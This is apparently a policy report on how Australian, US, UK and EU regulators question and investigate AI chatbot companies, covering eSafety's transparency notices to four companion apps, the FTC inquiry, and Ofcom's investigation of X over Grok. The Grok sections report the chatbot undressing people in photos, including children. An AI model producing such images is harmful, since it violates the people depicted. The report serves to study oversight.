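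eSafety can order a single report, order a series of reports at regular intervals, or request certain information within 30 days, as it explains in *Responses to transparency notices*. Only the orders carry civil penalties. eSafety puts the maximum for failing to answer one at A$825,000 per contravention, far below the A$49.5 million that some accounts give. The larger sum applies to breaches of Australia's industry codes and standards.

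A regulator needs to know a fair amount about chatbots to ask useful questions about them. If it asks a general question, such as how a company protects children, the company can simply send back its published policies. When eSafety questioned four makers of companion chatbots in October 2025, it asked how many models each company used, their names and version numbers, and whether the company had built them, bought them or taken them from a community that shares models online. It also asked which safety tools covered the training data, the users' prompts and the models' replies, according to eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*. It defined terms such as "system prompt" and "fine-tuning" (further training that adapts a model to a particular job), which made it harder for a company to answer a slightly different question.

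The detail was useful with a company called Chai, which disclosed that an outside partner hosted one of its models and checked what users typed but not what the model wrote back. A question about Chai's safety policy would probably not have revealed this.

eSafety's question about accuracy worked less well. It asked for the "error rate" of each safety tool, which it defined as the percentage of incorrect predictions. Suppose that one message in 1,000 is harmful. A filter that never blocks anything is wrong about only that one message, so its error rate is an impressive 0.1%. Engineers usually prefer to measure recall, the share of harmful messages that a filter catches, and precision, the share of blocked messages that really were harmful. eSafety also asked for each tool's "confidence score", which by its own definition describes a single prediction and not a tool.

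None of the four companies gave comparable figures for their filters. Chub AI had no figures. Nomi had stopped recording them for some tools and did not know them for others, and Chai rated its tools' error only as high, medium or low. Character.AI said it measured precision and recall, but the published summary contains no results. A technologist drafting the notice would probably have asked each company what share of a set of known harmful messages its filter caught, and when it last checked.

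### What eSafety found in four companion chatbots

eSafety sent the notices on 16 October 2025 to the companies behind Character.AI, Chai, Nomi and Chub AI, and asked about the three months to 30 September. It published its findings on 24 March 2026, just over five months later.

Character.AI was an obvious choice, since 5% of Australian children aged 10 to 17 had tried it, more than any other companion. The other three had far fewer users. In eSafety's survey of 1,950 children, about 1% had used Chai and 0.3%, or roughly six children, had used Nomi. Overall, 79% had used an AI assistant or companion, but only 8% had used a companion.

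ChatGPT and Grok, which have far more users, were not on the list. Officials expected someone in parliament to ask why, and their prepared answer was partly about workload. eSafety generally considers four companies the right number for one round of notices, because more would delay its review of the answers and its report. This is unusually direct evidence about capacity, because eSafety had the legal power to question more companies.

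The notices covered harms including self-harm, pornography and new child abuse material, which is not already in databases of confirmed images. The table gives the shares of each company's models on which it used safety tools. eSafety left out models that do not generate content, so the shares do not always add up to 100%.

| Service | Checks on users' prompts | Checks on the models' replies | Trust and safety staff |
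|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | All models | All relevant models | 37 |
| Chai | 33% of models, plus 11% that its outside partner checked; nothing on 22% | All relevant models that it hosted, but not the one its partner hosted | 6.5 |
| Nomi | 67% for child abuse material; 50% for self-harm and pornography | 50% for child abuse material; eSafety's other figures conflict | None dedicated, out of 7 employees |
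| Chub AI | 56% for child abuse material, using only a list of banned words; nothing for self-harm or pornography | None | None |

The percentages are less precise than they look. eSafety did not publish the number of models, but Nomi's percentages are all multiples of a sixth, and Chai's and Chub AI's are nearly all multiples of a ninth. Nomi therefore probably had six models, so "50%" would mean three of them. The percentages also don't reflect how much each model was used. Nomi did not check prompts for self-harm on some models, including its own proprietary one. If that model wrote most of what users read, most conversations were not checked for self-harm.

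eSafety also made an apparent mistake in its figures for Nomi's replies. The main text has Nomi failing to check for self-harm on 17% of its models, while the description of the chart gives 17% as the share that it did check, and 83% as the share that it did not. The figures for pornography conflict in the same way. Readers cannot tell whether Nomi missed one model in six or five in six, and any officer who wants to measure its progress will have to go back to the original answers.

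The companies' staffing figures are easier to interpret. Character.AI's 37 people included 16 moderators, 11 of them contractors, and five engineers who spent at least half their time on safety. Chub AI had nobody doing this work, and Nomi said its seven employees shared it.

The companies' complaint figures do not show which service was safest. Over the three months, Character.AI confirmed 1,527 user reports about child abuse material and 3,164 about pornography, while Nomi confirmed two about child abuse material and none about pornography. But Character.AI had far more users. Under the notices, a report counted only if the content broke the company's own terms of service, so a company can improve its figures by having fewer rules. Chub AI's terms did not mention pornography, so it had no pornography breaches to count.

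None of the four had a reliable way to check users' ages. They relied on app store ratings or on what users said when they signed up. Nomi's penalty for people who repeatedly asked for child abuse material was a seven-day suspension, which eSafety considered inappropriate.

### What changed afterwards

Chub AI left Australia on 1 October 2025, after eSafety had begun discussing the company's duties with it. eSafety still sent the formal notice two weeks later in case the service came back. Before leaving, Chub AI had shown Australians who searched for certain characters a message that ended "Please use a VPN", software that can hide a user's location. Anyone who followed that advice could probably get round the later block as well.

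Character.AI introduced age checks for Australians in early 2026 and closed its chat function to under-18s. Nomi added a hidden instruction to every companion to refuse child abuse content and not to encourage self-harm, and promised further age checks. Chai now requires a subscription to chat in Australia, which will keep out many children but does not check anyone's age.

eSafety called these changes positive developments, and some probably followed from its questions. Other pressures were also at work. Chai described its new policy to eSafety as of 8 March 2026, the day before enforceable codes on age-restricted material took effect for chatbots. Those codes require companion services either to stop generating sexually explicit material or to check ages, and also to offer users crisis information. Character.AI was fighting lawsuits in the United States. The notices may have mattered most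 by making companies think about Australian law a few months before they had to obey it.

The March report is a summary that omits details eSafety considered too sensitive to release. It is the only report on eSafety's page for AI services, and no fuller version of the companies' answers has appeared. The notices were one-off, so none of the four companies has to report again. eSafety uses a better method for child sexual abuse and extortion on large platforms. Its notices required eight services, including Apple, Google and Meta, to answer the same questions every six months for two years. Similar recurring notices for chatbots would show whether Nomi has hired anyone.

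Regulators may have little time left to question Character.AI. The company announced in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it had begun bankruptcy proceedings in October to find a buyer, and would close the platform if no suitable bid emerged. A buyer would not have made Character.AI's statements to eSafety itself, so eSafety staff would need to know what those statements were and check whether they were still true.

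### The FTC's inquiry into companion chatbots

The FTC (2025) had started its own inquiry a month before eSafety, by a vote of 3-0, and it chose mostly larger companies. It sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies (which runs Character.AI), Meta, Meta's subsidiary Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Character.AI was the only service that both regulators questioned.

The FTC asked about eight subjects. Some resembled eSafety's, such as how the companies test for harm before and after release, how they reduce harm to children and how they enforce age limits. It also asked business questions about how the companies make money from users' engagement, how they develop and approve characters, what they tell parents, and what they do with personal information from conversations. These are good questions for a consumer protection agency, because a company that earns more when people keep talking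 has a reason not to interrupt a conversation that is becoming harmful.

The agency has not published any results. As of August 2026, its list of AI announcements included the start of the inquiry but no findings. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman, said in June that he expected to release the report "sometime next year". He told MLex (2026), a news service that covers regulation, that such studies usually take about five years. He kept the number of companies small so the report would not describe an industry that had since changed.

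He is right to worry, because by 2027 the earliest answers will be more than a year old and Character.AI may have closed. The FTC has published faster before. It issued a staff report on partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies in January 2025, a year after sending its orders, and initial findings on personalised pricing about six months after sending the orders for that study. Both came out in the last days of the previous leadership, which had reasons to hurry, but they show that the agency can release partial results while a study continues. State legislators could use partial results now. According to MLex, more than 35 states have introduced or enacted restrictions on companion chatbots, and Ferguson hopes that the report will help them.

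Ferguson also said he wanted the study before any lawsuits because he didn't "want to learn about the market through enforcement." He said the answers would help the FTC work out what consumers expect from chatbots, and so whether a company's claims about them are false. The FTC prefers individual lawsuits, but its chairman thinks it first needs to study the whole market, which weakens the case for relying on lawsuits alone.

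In October 2026 the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in a separate investigation into possible consumer protection violations, which it had opened that summer. It asked for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). OpenAI is now answering both the FTC's study and this investigation. If the two teams share what they learn, staff who have read OpenAI's answers about companions would know better which documents to demand.

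### Ofcom has documents but no common measure

Ofcom depends less on one-off questions because it already collects companies' risk assessments, but it has more trouble comparing them. Mark Bunting told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in October 2025 that "there is currently no industry standard for what safety looks like online" (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2025). He said that collecting data from companies about their users' experiences was, as far as Ofcom knew, new for any regulator in this field. He said Ofcom would start by setting out which measures companies could use and how to interpret them, and that the industry would take some time to apply them consistently.

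Among the chatbot companies that answered eSafety, one measured precision and recall, another gave a verbal rating, and two had little or nothing. A regulator could not tell from their answers which filter was best. Comparing the filters would be easy if each company ran the same test prompts, graded the replies by the same rules and reported the results in the same form. Writing and updating those prompts would be skilled work.

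Bunting also said that Ofcom was looking to the largest platforms for data on content they had wrongly acted against. These errors are easier to count than harmful replies that a filter missed, because users complain when a platform removes a harmless post, whereas a teenager who wanted to read a harmful reply won't report it. A measure of safety has to include those missed replies, which a company can find only by searching for them.

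Dame Melanie Dawes told the same committee that Ofcom often has no need to use its formal powers to get data, because companies have already disclosed the information or it is public. Skipping a formal notice saves time, but a company that misleads Ofcom in reply to one faces penalties, so the informal route works best for facts that Ofcom can check itself.

### How far to trust the answers

eSafety did not test or independently verify what the four companion companies told it. It said that it expects companies to answer truthfully. The companies did admit to some very unflattering things, such as having no safety staff, and there is little reason to doubt those admissions. The flattering answers need checking. Character.AI said it had filters on the replies of all its relevant models, yet in the same three months it confirmed thousands of reports of material that breaks its rules. Some of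 those reports may have concerned material that users uploaded or characters they created. Without tests, nobody outside the company knows how much its filters let through.

Chai's answers show why a few test conversations would have helped. eSafety listed Chai among the services that did not direct users to help when their messages mentioned self-harm. In the same report, Chai described a special model that answered such messages with "resources and de-escalation". Chai was still introducing a system for redirecting messages, so the two accounts may have been accurate at different times. An officer with a test account could have checked in an afternoon what the app did by then, but not what it had done in July.

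Some answers also need an engineer to interpret them. Chai told eSafety that it used a "reward model", which scores possible replies, to prevent harmful ones. A company can use a reward model during training to discourage bad replies, or during a conversation to choose the best of several. Neither use is the same as a filter that blocks a reply before the user sees it. All four companies said they did not use sentiment analysis, software that judges whether a text is positive or negative. Chai argued that this was the wrong tool for fiction, and said it tried to detect what a user intended. The argument is reasonable, because a user can write a sad story without needing help. But a company without a good detector could make the same argument, so someone would have to examine Chai's alternative to know whether it works.

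The information in notices can also be out of date by the time it is published. By the time eSafety published its findings, one service had left Australia and another had closed its chats to children. The three companies other than Chub AI were also using people's conversations to train their models further, so the models could change without anyone deciding to release a new one. Unlike tests, however, notices can cover a period before the regulator was paying attention.

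Regulators can punish companies for lying or staying silent, and they have punished some of them. eSafety fined X A$610,500 over its response to a 2023 notice about child abuse material, and fined Telegram A$957,780 for answering 160 days late. It gave Google a formal warning for failing to answer some questions adequately. In January 2024 it issued a formal notification that X had given an inaccurate and incomplete reply about online hate. Ofcom fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring its requests.

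The penalties have been hard to collect. Telegram and X did not pay. X lost its court challenge in October 2024 and again on appeal, but eSafety's case to enforce the penalty was still going in April 2026, more than two years after it began. 4chan's lawyer said it would pay "when pigs fly". Even so, most companies answer. By April 2026, eSafety had issued 35 notices and taken action over four.

A regulator can easily punish a company for not answering, because it can see that the deadline has passed. To punish a false answer, it has to find out that the answer is false, so a company that expects no checks has less to fear from lying. eSafety does check answers in another area, Australia's minimum age for social media accounts. By April 2026 it had sent 27 notices to 10 platforms, and it was testing the apps itself and sending follow-up questions to confirm the companies' answers. In Britain,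 Ofcom can prosecute senior managers and inspect premises, which makes lying riskier, but its staff would still need some reason to suspect a lie.

### Where the information goes

Regulators' staff need to be able to find the answers, test results and risk assessments they have collected. Ofcom is building a data lake, a central store that holds information in both its original form and cleaned-up versions. It is describing and cataloguing online safety datasets for this store so that staff can use them for machine learning and for AI tools that search on a person's behalf. To prepare, Ofcom has agreed internal definitions for different types of data and made its terminology consistent. Without consistent terms, a search for "chatbot" would miss records labelled "AI assistant".

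Ofcom's data lake may not help it supervise chatbots. Ofcom presents the data lake mainly as a way to make information more useful to industry and the public. Its firm plans for 2026/27 concern radio spectrum licences, and it has not set a date for the online safety data. It refers to "reusable" data sets, which suggests research data more than the confidential documents that companies hand over. Ofcom does not say whether the data lake will include risk assessments or the results of its chatbot tests.

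Evidence for a legal case needs a different kind of system. Investigators must be able to prove who took a screenshot, when they took it and that nobody has altered it since. They must also restrict who can read a company's confidential answers, whereas a data lake is useful because many people can search it. Ofcom has published much less about how it stores case files than about the data lake.

To learn whether Snap improved My AI's handling of self-harm, for example, a supervisor would want Snap's risk assessments, its replies to information notices, any notice of an update and the transcripts of Ofcom's own tests. Different teams may hold these records. The supervisor could put them in order only if each one included the product's name, the date and whatever the company said about the model and its instructions at the time. The model's name alone is not enough, because the same model can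 behave quite differently two months later. Ofcom would not need an expensive system for this, since a well-kept table of the dozen or so chatbots that children use most would cover the essentials.

The FTC's best-known information system is Consumer Sentinel, a database of complaints from the public that law enforcement agencies across the United States can search. It reveals fraud well, because people who lose money tend to report it, but it will reveal much less about companion chatbots. The FTC holds the answers to its companion inquiry separately, and the law limits what it can publish from them because they are likely to contain trade secrets. The public report may therefore describe the companies as a group, in which case only FTC staff could compare one company's answers with its later behaviour.

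eSafety has published a lot about its notices but little about where it keeps the answers. It protects some of them firmly. In its work on the minimum age, it claimed public interest immunity, a legal ground for withholding information, over the figures for individual platforms, because their release could harm its investigations. For the companion chatbots, the public has percentages, some of them contradictory, and the detail stays in eSafety's files. If Chub AI returns to Australia, the officer who deals with it will need to find the company's 2025 answers, understand the questions behind them and ask those questions again in the same words.

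## The Grok investigations and the speed of enforcement

Ofcom's investigation into X shows how an online safety regulator handles a generative AI feature that has gone badly wrong. Ofcom opened the case within a week of first contacting the company, and X announced restrictions on the feature three days later. Almost 11 months on, Ofcom has not said whether it thinks X broke the law.

### Ofcom's investigation into X

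Grok gained an "edit image" button just before Christmas 2025, according to Cyber Daily's *eSafety commissioner suggests action to be taken against Grok* (2026). Users soon asked it to undress people in photographs, including children, and the resulting images spread on X. Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

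Ofcom contacted X on Monday 5 January 2026 and gave it until that Friday to explain how it was protecting people in Britain. X replied on time, and xAI replied the same day. Ofcom (2026) opened a broad formal investigation on 12 January. It asked whether X had assessed the risk of illegal content and reassessed it before making any significant change, whether it took illegal images down quickly, and whether it kept children away from pornography.

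On 15 January, X said it had taken steps to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Ofcom welcomed this but continued its investigation. It sent X information notices the week after it opened the case and was still sending more in early February, when it warned that such investigations typically take months. It then published little about the case until the autumn, apart from announcing its own tests of Grok in February.

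On 14 October, 275 days after opening the investigation, Ofcom narrowed it to illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) describes a fault, revealed by the evidence, that let accounts X had not verified as belonging to adults reach pornography behind its age gates. Ofcom said the fault appeared only under specific conditions and was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had prompted the case. X fixed it immediately.

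Because of that fix, Ofcom set aside the part of its investigation covering duties to protect children from harmful content. It made no finding on those duties and may return to them if new information emerges. It is still investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risk of illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent and child sexual abuse material.

Ofcom promised a further update before the end of 2026, but by early December it had not published one. It also had not issued a provisional notice of contravention, which sets out a suspected breach and invites the company to reply.

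Ofcom's scrutiny usefully led X to fix a fault in its age gate. But the fault concerned which accounts could open which posts, so it reveals little about whether Ofcom can judge an image generator's filters, which is the harder part of the case.

### The standalone Grok service and the other regulators

The Online Safety Act mostly does not cover images that a chatbot makes for one user alone, so Ofcom could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images, even though the harm to the person in the photograph might be the same.

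In February, Ofcom was still demanding answers from xAI about the risks of the standalone service and considering a separate case about age checks for pornography. Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulatory decisions, records that Ofcom decided xAI was outside its jurisdiction, which overstates what Ofcom decided.

From 6 February 2026, Parliament made it a crime to create or request intimate images of adults without their consent. This exposed users to prosecution but did not extend Ofcom's powers over the service. The consultation that opened in December should eventually close that gap. According to The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026), the minister Ian Murray said the consultation was about how to regulate these services, not whether to.

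Three other regulators opened cases with different limits.

| Regulator | Opened | What it is examining | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | 12 January 2026 | X's duties on illegal content | No provisional notice by early December |
| Information Commissioner's Office | 3 February 2026 | How X and xAI used personal data in developing and running Grok | No known outcome |
| eSafety | 2025 for X, January 2026 for xAI | Child sexual exploitation material | Both cases pending in early 2026 |
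| European Commission | 26 January 2026 | How X assessed and reduced the risks from Grok | Undecided on 3 December |

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, does not have Ofcom's problem with private images. Figueiredo (2026) explains in *X, X.AI face parallel UK probes over Grok* that a photograph of an identifiable person is personal data wherever someone uploads it, so the ICO can investigate both X and X.AI. It is also asking whether they built in safeguards against harmful images. The commissioner, John Edwards, resigned in June over "inappropriate" humour, according to Stan (2026) in *UK's top data and AI regulator quits in a historic first*.

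The ICO has moved faster when it was not trying to prove a breach. Poireault (2026) reports in *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* that ten leading AI companies committed to data protection improvements in October, after the ICO issued a call for evidence. A pledge is much easier to obtain than a finding that will survive an appeal, but someone still has to check that the companies keep it.

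eSafety was in touch with Ofcom from the start. eSafety's *LOG 179 Document Set* (2026) includes an email that Julie Inman Grant, the eSafety Commissioner, sent to Ofcom on 9 January. She wrote that eSafety had put specific questions to X the day before, and a colleague offered Ofcom a call the following week.

Unlike Ofcom, eSafety could investigate the standalone service through an industry standard that applies to xAI directly. However, its codes and standards cover child sexual exploitation material but not intimate images of adults, according to a brief that eSafety officials prepared in January. eSafety can have particular images of adults removed, but it cannot use the codes against a feature that keeps producing them. Inman Grant's *Senate Estimates Opening Statement* described both Grok-related cases as pending in early 2026.

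The European Commission's case has produced the clearest public evidence about X's preparations, and that evidence came from reading documents. X has published three annual reports on its systemic risks, and Vergnolle found that none of them mentioned Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. Noticing the omission required no machine-learning skill, and the Commission could have challenged X about it before the scandal.

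Vergnolle calls the case a make-or-break test for European law, partly because the US government is pressing Europe to enforce that law less. She doubts that regulators who cannot act against plainly illegal images will be able to act against addictive design or disinformation.

One regulator has finished its investigation. On 11 June, about five months after the scandal broke, Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, found that Grok's deepfakes had broken Canadian privacy law, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (2026). He has traditionally had no power to fine companies, which may have made a quick finding easier, since X had less reason to fight it. Even so, a regulator could evidently learn enough about Grok in that time to reach a legal conclusion.

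### Age-check cases

Anyone can start to test a pornography site's age checks by opening the site, so these age-check cases offer a rough way to see whether Ofcom moves faster when it does not have to understand a model.

| Service | Opened | Provisional notice | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVS Group, adult sites | Late July 2025 | 10 October 2025 | Early December 2025, £1 million fine |
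| Kick Online, motherless.com | 31 July 2025 | 19 November 2025 | 11 February 2026, £800,000 fine |
| Fapello | 19 November 2025 | 13 May 2026 | 9 July 2026, £600,000 fine |
| First Time Videos | 10 June 2025 | 30 March 2026 | None by 30 March 2026 |
| Novi, Joi.com | 15 January 2026 | None by June 2026 | None by June 2026 |
| X | 12 January 2026 | None by early December 2026 | None by early December 2026 |

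The three completed cases in the table took about four to eight months. A fourth, against Youngtek Solutions, took 258 days, according to dates in Digital Policy Alert. By October, the investigation into X had lasted longer than any of these, and X had not yet received a provisional notice.

Visible breaches seem to bring faster fines, though the comparison is crude. According to Digital Policy Alert, First Time Videos waited 293 days for a provisional notice. X had waited less time than that when Ofcom narrowed its case. Ofcom also opened many of the age-check cases as part of one enforcement programme, so its staff could reuse much of the work. X is also a far larger opponent than most pornography companies.

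Age checks can also require some judgement. AVS had installed what it called age verification, and Ofcom had to decide that it was not highly effective before imposing the £1 million fine.

Novi is the most revealing case because it runs an AI companion service, Joi.com, and Ofcom's concerns do not depend on how the model behaves. Ofcom (2026) estimated that the service reached nearly 6.5 million people a month worldwide in late 2025, including between 100,000 and 300,000 in Britain. It suspects that Joi.com lacked adequate age checks and that Novi failed to keep a written assessment of whether children were likely to use the site. An officer could check the age controls with a browser and ask Novi for the assessment. Yet in June, after about five months, the investigation was still open and Ofcom had issued no provisional notice (*Investigation into Novi Ltd's compliance*, 2026).

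By then Novi had waited longer for a provisional notice than AVS or Kick Online had, though not clearly longer than Fapello, which waited almost six months. If a simple complaint against an AI company can take this long, a shortage of machine-learning skill cannot fully explain the delay in the X case.

Ofcom had already used the same route against an AI service in 2025, when it fined Itai Tech, which ran the nudification site Undress.cc, £50,000 for failing to use highly effective age checks. In setting the fine, Ofcom took into account that the company had made the site unavailable in Britain. Ofcom could punish the missing age checks without analysing the software, but the fine did not settle whether a company may offer software that undresses people.

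Ofcom treated X's age-gate fault more leniently than some smaller companies' failings. It fined Youngtek eight months after the end of a breach that had lasted from 25 July to 22 September 2025. IRIS Merlin reports that Kick Online was also fined, even though it introduced an adequate age check after Ofcom's provisional decision. X fixed its fault and Ofcom made no finding. The difference may be justified, since X had age checks that failed under certain conditions, while Kick Online had gone months without adequate ones. But fining a large company for a fault it has already fixed would give it more reason to check its next feature before launch.

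### Where the time goes

Before Ofcom can punish a company, it must by law gather evidence, issue a provisional notice, consider the company's reply and make a final decision. In the AVS, Kick Online and Fapello cases, the last two steps took eight to 12 weeks. X has not yet reached that stage, so its right to reply cannot explain the delay so far. Nearly all the time has gone on collecting evidence and deciding whether it is strong enough.

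Large cases against big companies are slow even when they don't involve chatbots. The European Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and announced preliminary findings on scam advertisements on 3 December 2026, more than two and a half years later (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, European Commission, 2026). The Commission may never have needed to examine how an AI model works to prove that case. By that standard, 11 months without a provisional finding against X is not unusual.

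eSafety has defended its own pace in similar terms. In a later *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*, eSafety argued that regulators rarely achieve meaningful impact in months. It cited an Australian case against the supermarket Coles, which took more than four years to get from the conduct to a court outcome, and New Mexico's successful case against Meta, which began with an investigation in 2023. Both are fair comparisons for a lawsuit, but Coles's price tickets did not rewrite themselves while the lawyers prepared.

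Gaps in the law's scope have limited what Ofcom can cover more than they have slowed it down. Ofcom settled its position on xAI within about three weeks of opening the X case. The gaps may still add work, because lawyers disagree about whether posts from a platform's own chatbot account count as user-generated content, and Ofcom has to prepare for X to raise the point.

X does not appear to have gone to court over the Grok investigation, so litigation can have slowed it only indirectly. The risk of litigation does make Ofcom more careful. Cheshire told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that Ofcom would not take "stupid risk profiles on key legal cases" because much of what it does is "highly disputed". If a court threw out a finding against X, Ofcom would lose months of work and other companies would learn from X's tactics.

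Delay can cost a company little, as X's case in Australia shows. X fought eSafety's A$610,500 fine over its answers to a 2023 notice until May 2026, when the Federal Court ordered it, by consent, to pay A$650,000, according to eSafety's *X Corp penalised after failing to fully comply with transparency notice*. That was only A$39,500 more than the original fine, though the judge also ordered X to pay A$100,000 of eSafety's costs, as Newsday reports.

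X has also challenged the €120 million fine that the European Commission imposed on it for breaking transparency rules. The US government is joining the challenge, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. British officials are unlikely to ignore US support for X when they consider a case against the company.

Companies' lack of cooperation explains some delays much better than others. Ofcom sent Fapello an information notice in December 2025 and still lacked a full response when it issued its provisional notice the following May, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into the provider of fapello.com's compliance*. 4chan has refused to comply, arguing that British law should not apply to an American platform, as Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom fines adult website provider £1 million* (2025) reports.

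X has behaved differently in this investigation, meeting Ofcom's first deadline, restricting Grok within days and repairing its age gates when Ofcom raised the problem. In May it also made public commitments on hate and terror content. Ofcom has not announced any penalty against X over its replies in the Grok case, though the quality of those replies is not public.

Snapchat chose to settle its dispute with Ofcom over its illegal content risk assessment. Ofcom doubted the assessment, and Snapchat's first revision did not satisfy it. After Ofcom said it was considering enforcement action, Snapchat agreed to reassess every harm, and by January 2026 Ofcom had obtained a materially better assessment without imposing a fine. Ofcom could judge whether Snapchat had described its risks honestly by comparing the company's ratings with evidence of illegal activity on the app. In X's case, Ofcom has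 to judge whether the safeguards on a particular feature were good enough, and X announced changes to those safeguards the week the investigation began.

### What Ofcom did not know about Grok

Cheshire's remark that Ofcom did not know what Grok had done until it investigated is the most direct evidence that technical understanding was a problem, but the remark covers two kinds of ignorance.

Without information from X and xAI, Ofcom could not know which filters had failed, how many British users had seen the images or whether anyone had assessed the risk before launch. Every regulator starts an investigation without such facts, and information notices exist to obtain them. The companies themselves may not have had good answers. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users.

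Anybody with an account could see Grok's new editing button and many of the images it produced. Regulators already knew about this kind of harm. eSafety had formally warned a provider of two nudification services in September 2025, and Ofcom had fined the company behind Undress.cc. Someone at Ofcom who tried the button with those cases in mind would probably have discovered within an afternoon that it undressed people, but Ofcom does not seem to have had anyone doing that over Christmas.

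The remark is still weak evidence about Ofcom's staff. Cheshire is not an engineer and was new to Ofcom. He was explaining to MPs why Ofcom is careful about the law, and its specialists may well have known more than he did.

It is also hard to tell whether Ofcom had X's assessment of illegal harms, which could have given it advance warning. Companies need not send Ofcom their risk assessments unless it asks. When a member of the public asked whether X had submitted the assessment, Ofcom replied that the law prevented it from saying. If Ofcom had the assessment, its staff could have checked it for mentions of Grok, as Vergnolle did with X's European reports.

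The remaining questions in the investigation need different skills. Dates and documents can show whether X reassessed its risks before the button appeared. A data analyst could use X's records to work out how quickly it took images down. Only judging whether Grok's safeguards were adequate clearly needs someone who understands image generators, because X could argue that no filter would have caught every prompt. Ofcom was still gathering evidence in October and has not revealed which of these questions is holding up the case. A lack of technical skill may have slowed the investigation, but nothing published proves this, and procedure and legal caution explain most of the delay just as well.

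According to Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*, Inman Grant argued in November 2026 that regulators need stronger technical capabilities and the power to examine AI systems independently, because a company's assurances cannot show whether its safeguards work. Better tests would have helped Ofcom most in the last week of December, before there was anything to investigate.

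### Enforcement time and product time

Grok's editing button was restricted about three weeks after its launch. By early December, Ofcom's investigation had lasted more than 15 times as long. If a company releases eight versions of a chatbot's model a year, as assumed earlier, it would release about seven during an investigation of that length. The faulty code that made Grok echo extremist posts in July 2025 was live for about 16 hours, much less than the four days Ofcom gave X for its urgent first deadline in January.

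Even the fastest age-check case in the table took about four months. Ofcom can probably shorten its investigations, but no fair process will finish before a company's next update. Ofcom's quickest tool is a letter or a phone call. X restricted Grok ten days after Ofcom first contacted it, but Ofcom's contact was not the only cause, because ministers, journalists and other regulators were pressing X at the same time. Early contact also works only once someone has noticed the problem.

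Fines are meant to make companies check a feature before they release it. If Ofcom finds that X launched image editing without reassessing the risks, the lesson will apply to the next feature too, and Ofcom could prove the failure largely from X's own documents. A finding that a particular filter was inadequate would be useful for less time, because X may already have replaced the filter.

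## Whether knowledge survives changes of staff and leadership

Ofcom opened its investigation into X under one chair and will finish it under another. Long cases and 20-year settlements often outlast the people who begin them, and the chatbots change in the meantime. New leaders may also choose a different policy, which their successors can reverse. Lost knowledge, such as how staff ran a test, is harder to recover because leaders cannot restore it by order. Recent events at the FTC clearly show a change of policy. Evidence of lost knowledge is thinner for every regulator, partly because none publishes much about who remains in its technical teams.

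### What a regulator has to keep

Staff need a chatbot's earlier answers in full to judge whether it has got worse. A note from March that it "handled self-harm badly" gives them little to compare with its answers in December.

They also need tests they can repeat. Saving the prompts is easy, but keeping the grading consistent is harder. A regulator may use an AI model to mark thousands of replies, and the model's supplier may withdraw it a year later. A new grader will mark some replies differently, so a chatbot could seem to improve when only the marking had changed. The regulator can mark the old conversations again with the new grader, but only if it kept them and not just the scores.

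Files tend to record decisions more reliably than the reasons for them. Suppose a supervisor accepts a company's argument that a stricter filter would block too many harmless conversations. Two years later, filters have improved enough that the argument no longer holds, but a new supervisor who finds only the word "accepted" in the file has no reason to reopen the question.

Staff do not write down everything they know. The engineer who ran a test may remember which prompts gave erratic results, or that a company's first answer to a question is usually incomplete. Colleagues can learn this by working alongside the engineer, but not once the engineer has left.

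Research on public agencies suggests that they can lose knowledge when policy changes. In 2007 the political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty used a mathematical model to argue that officials who care about policy will work to become experts if they have secure jobs and some influence over decisions. If new leaders take away that influence, the experts have less reason to stay or to keep learning. Alexander Bolton, John de Figueiredo and David Lewis studied American federal personnel records from 1988 to 2011 and found that senior career officials were more likely to leave after presidential elections, particularly from agencies whose outlook differed from the new president's. Neither study was about technologists, who can also leave for much better pay.

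### The FTC's removed posts and the Rytr order

In October 2025 WIRED reported that the FTC had removed or redirected articles about AI that its staff published while Lina Khan was chair. *FTC removes Lina Khan-era posts about AI risks and open source* (Bellan, 2025) lists three of them: "Consumers Are Voicing Concerns About AI" from October 2023, "On Open-Weights Foundation Models" from July 2024, and "AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm" from 3 January 2025, shortly before Khan left. The agency gave no explanation, according to Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts*.

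New policy could explain the removal of the two posts about harm to consumers, since the Trump administration wants agencies to put fewer obstacles in the way of AI companies. It explains the third removal less well. In that post, on open-weights models, which anyone can download and run, Khan's staff argued for openness, according to Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI*. The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, also encourages open models. The agency may simply have been clearing out its previous leadership's work.

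The FTC probably lost little knowledge when it took the posts down. They were short public articles, and anyone who knows the titles can find copies in web archives. Federal law also requires agencies to preserve their records even when they remove a web page. But new employees, and officials in the many states now writing chatbot laws, are unlikely to search an archive for articles they have never heard of. The agency gave no reason for removing the posts, so its future staff cannot tell whether it found a mistake in them or just disliked them.

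The FTC explained its decision on the AI writing tool Rytr much better. The 2024 settlement had banned the company from offering services likely to help people write false or misleading reviews, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025). On 22 December 2025 the agency set the settlement aside. It concluded that the facts in its own complaint did not amount to a breach of section 5 and that the order burdened innovation without benefiting consumers, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*.

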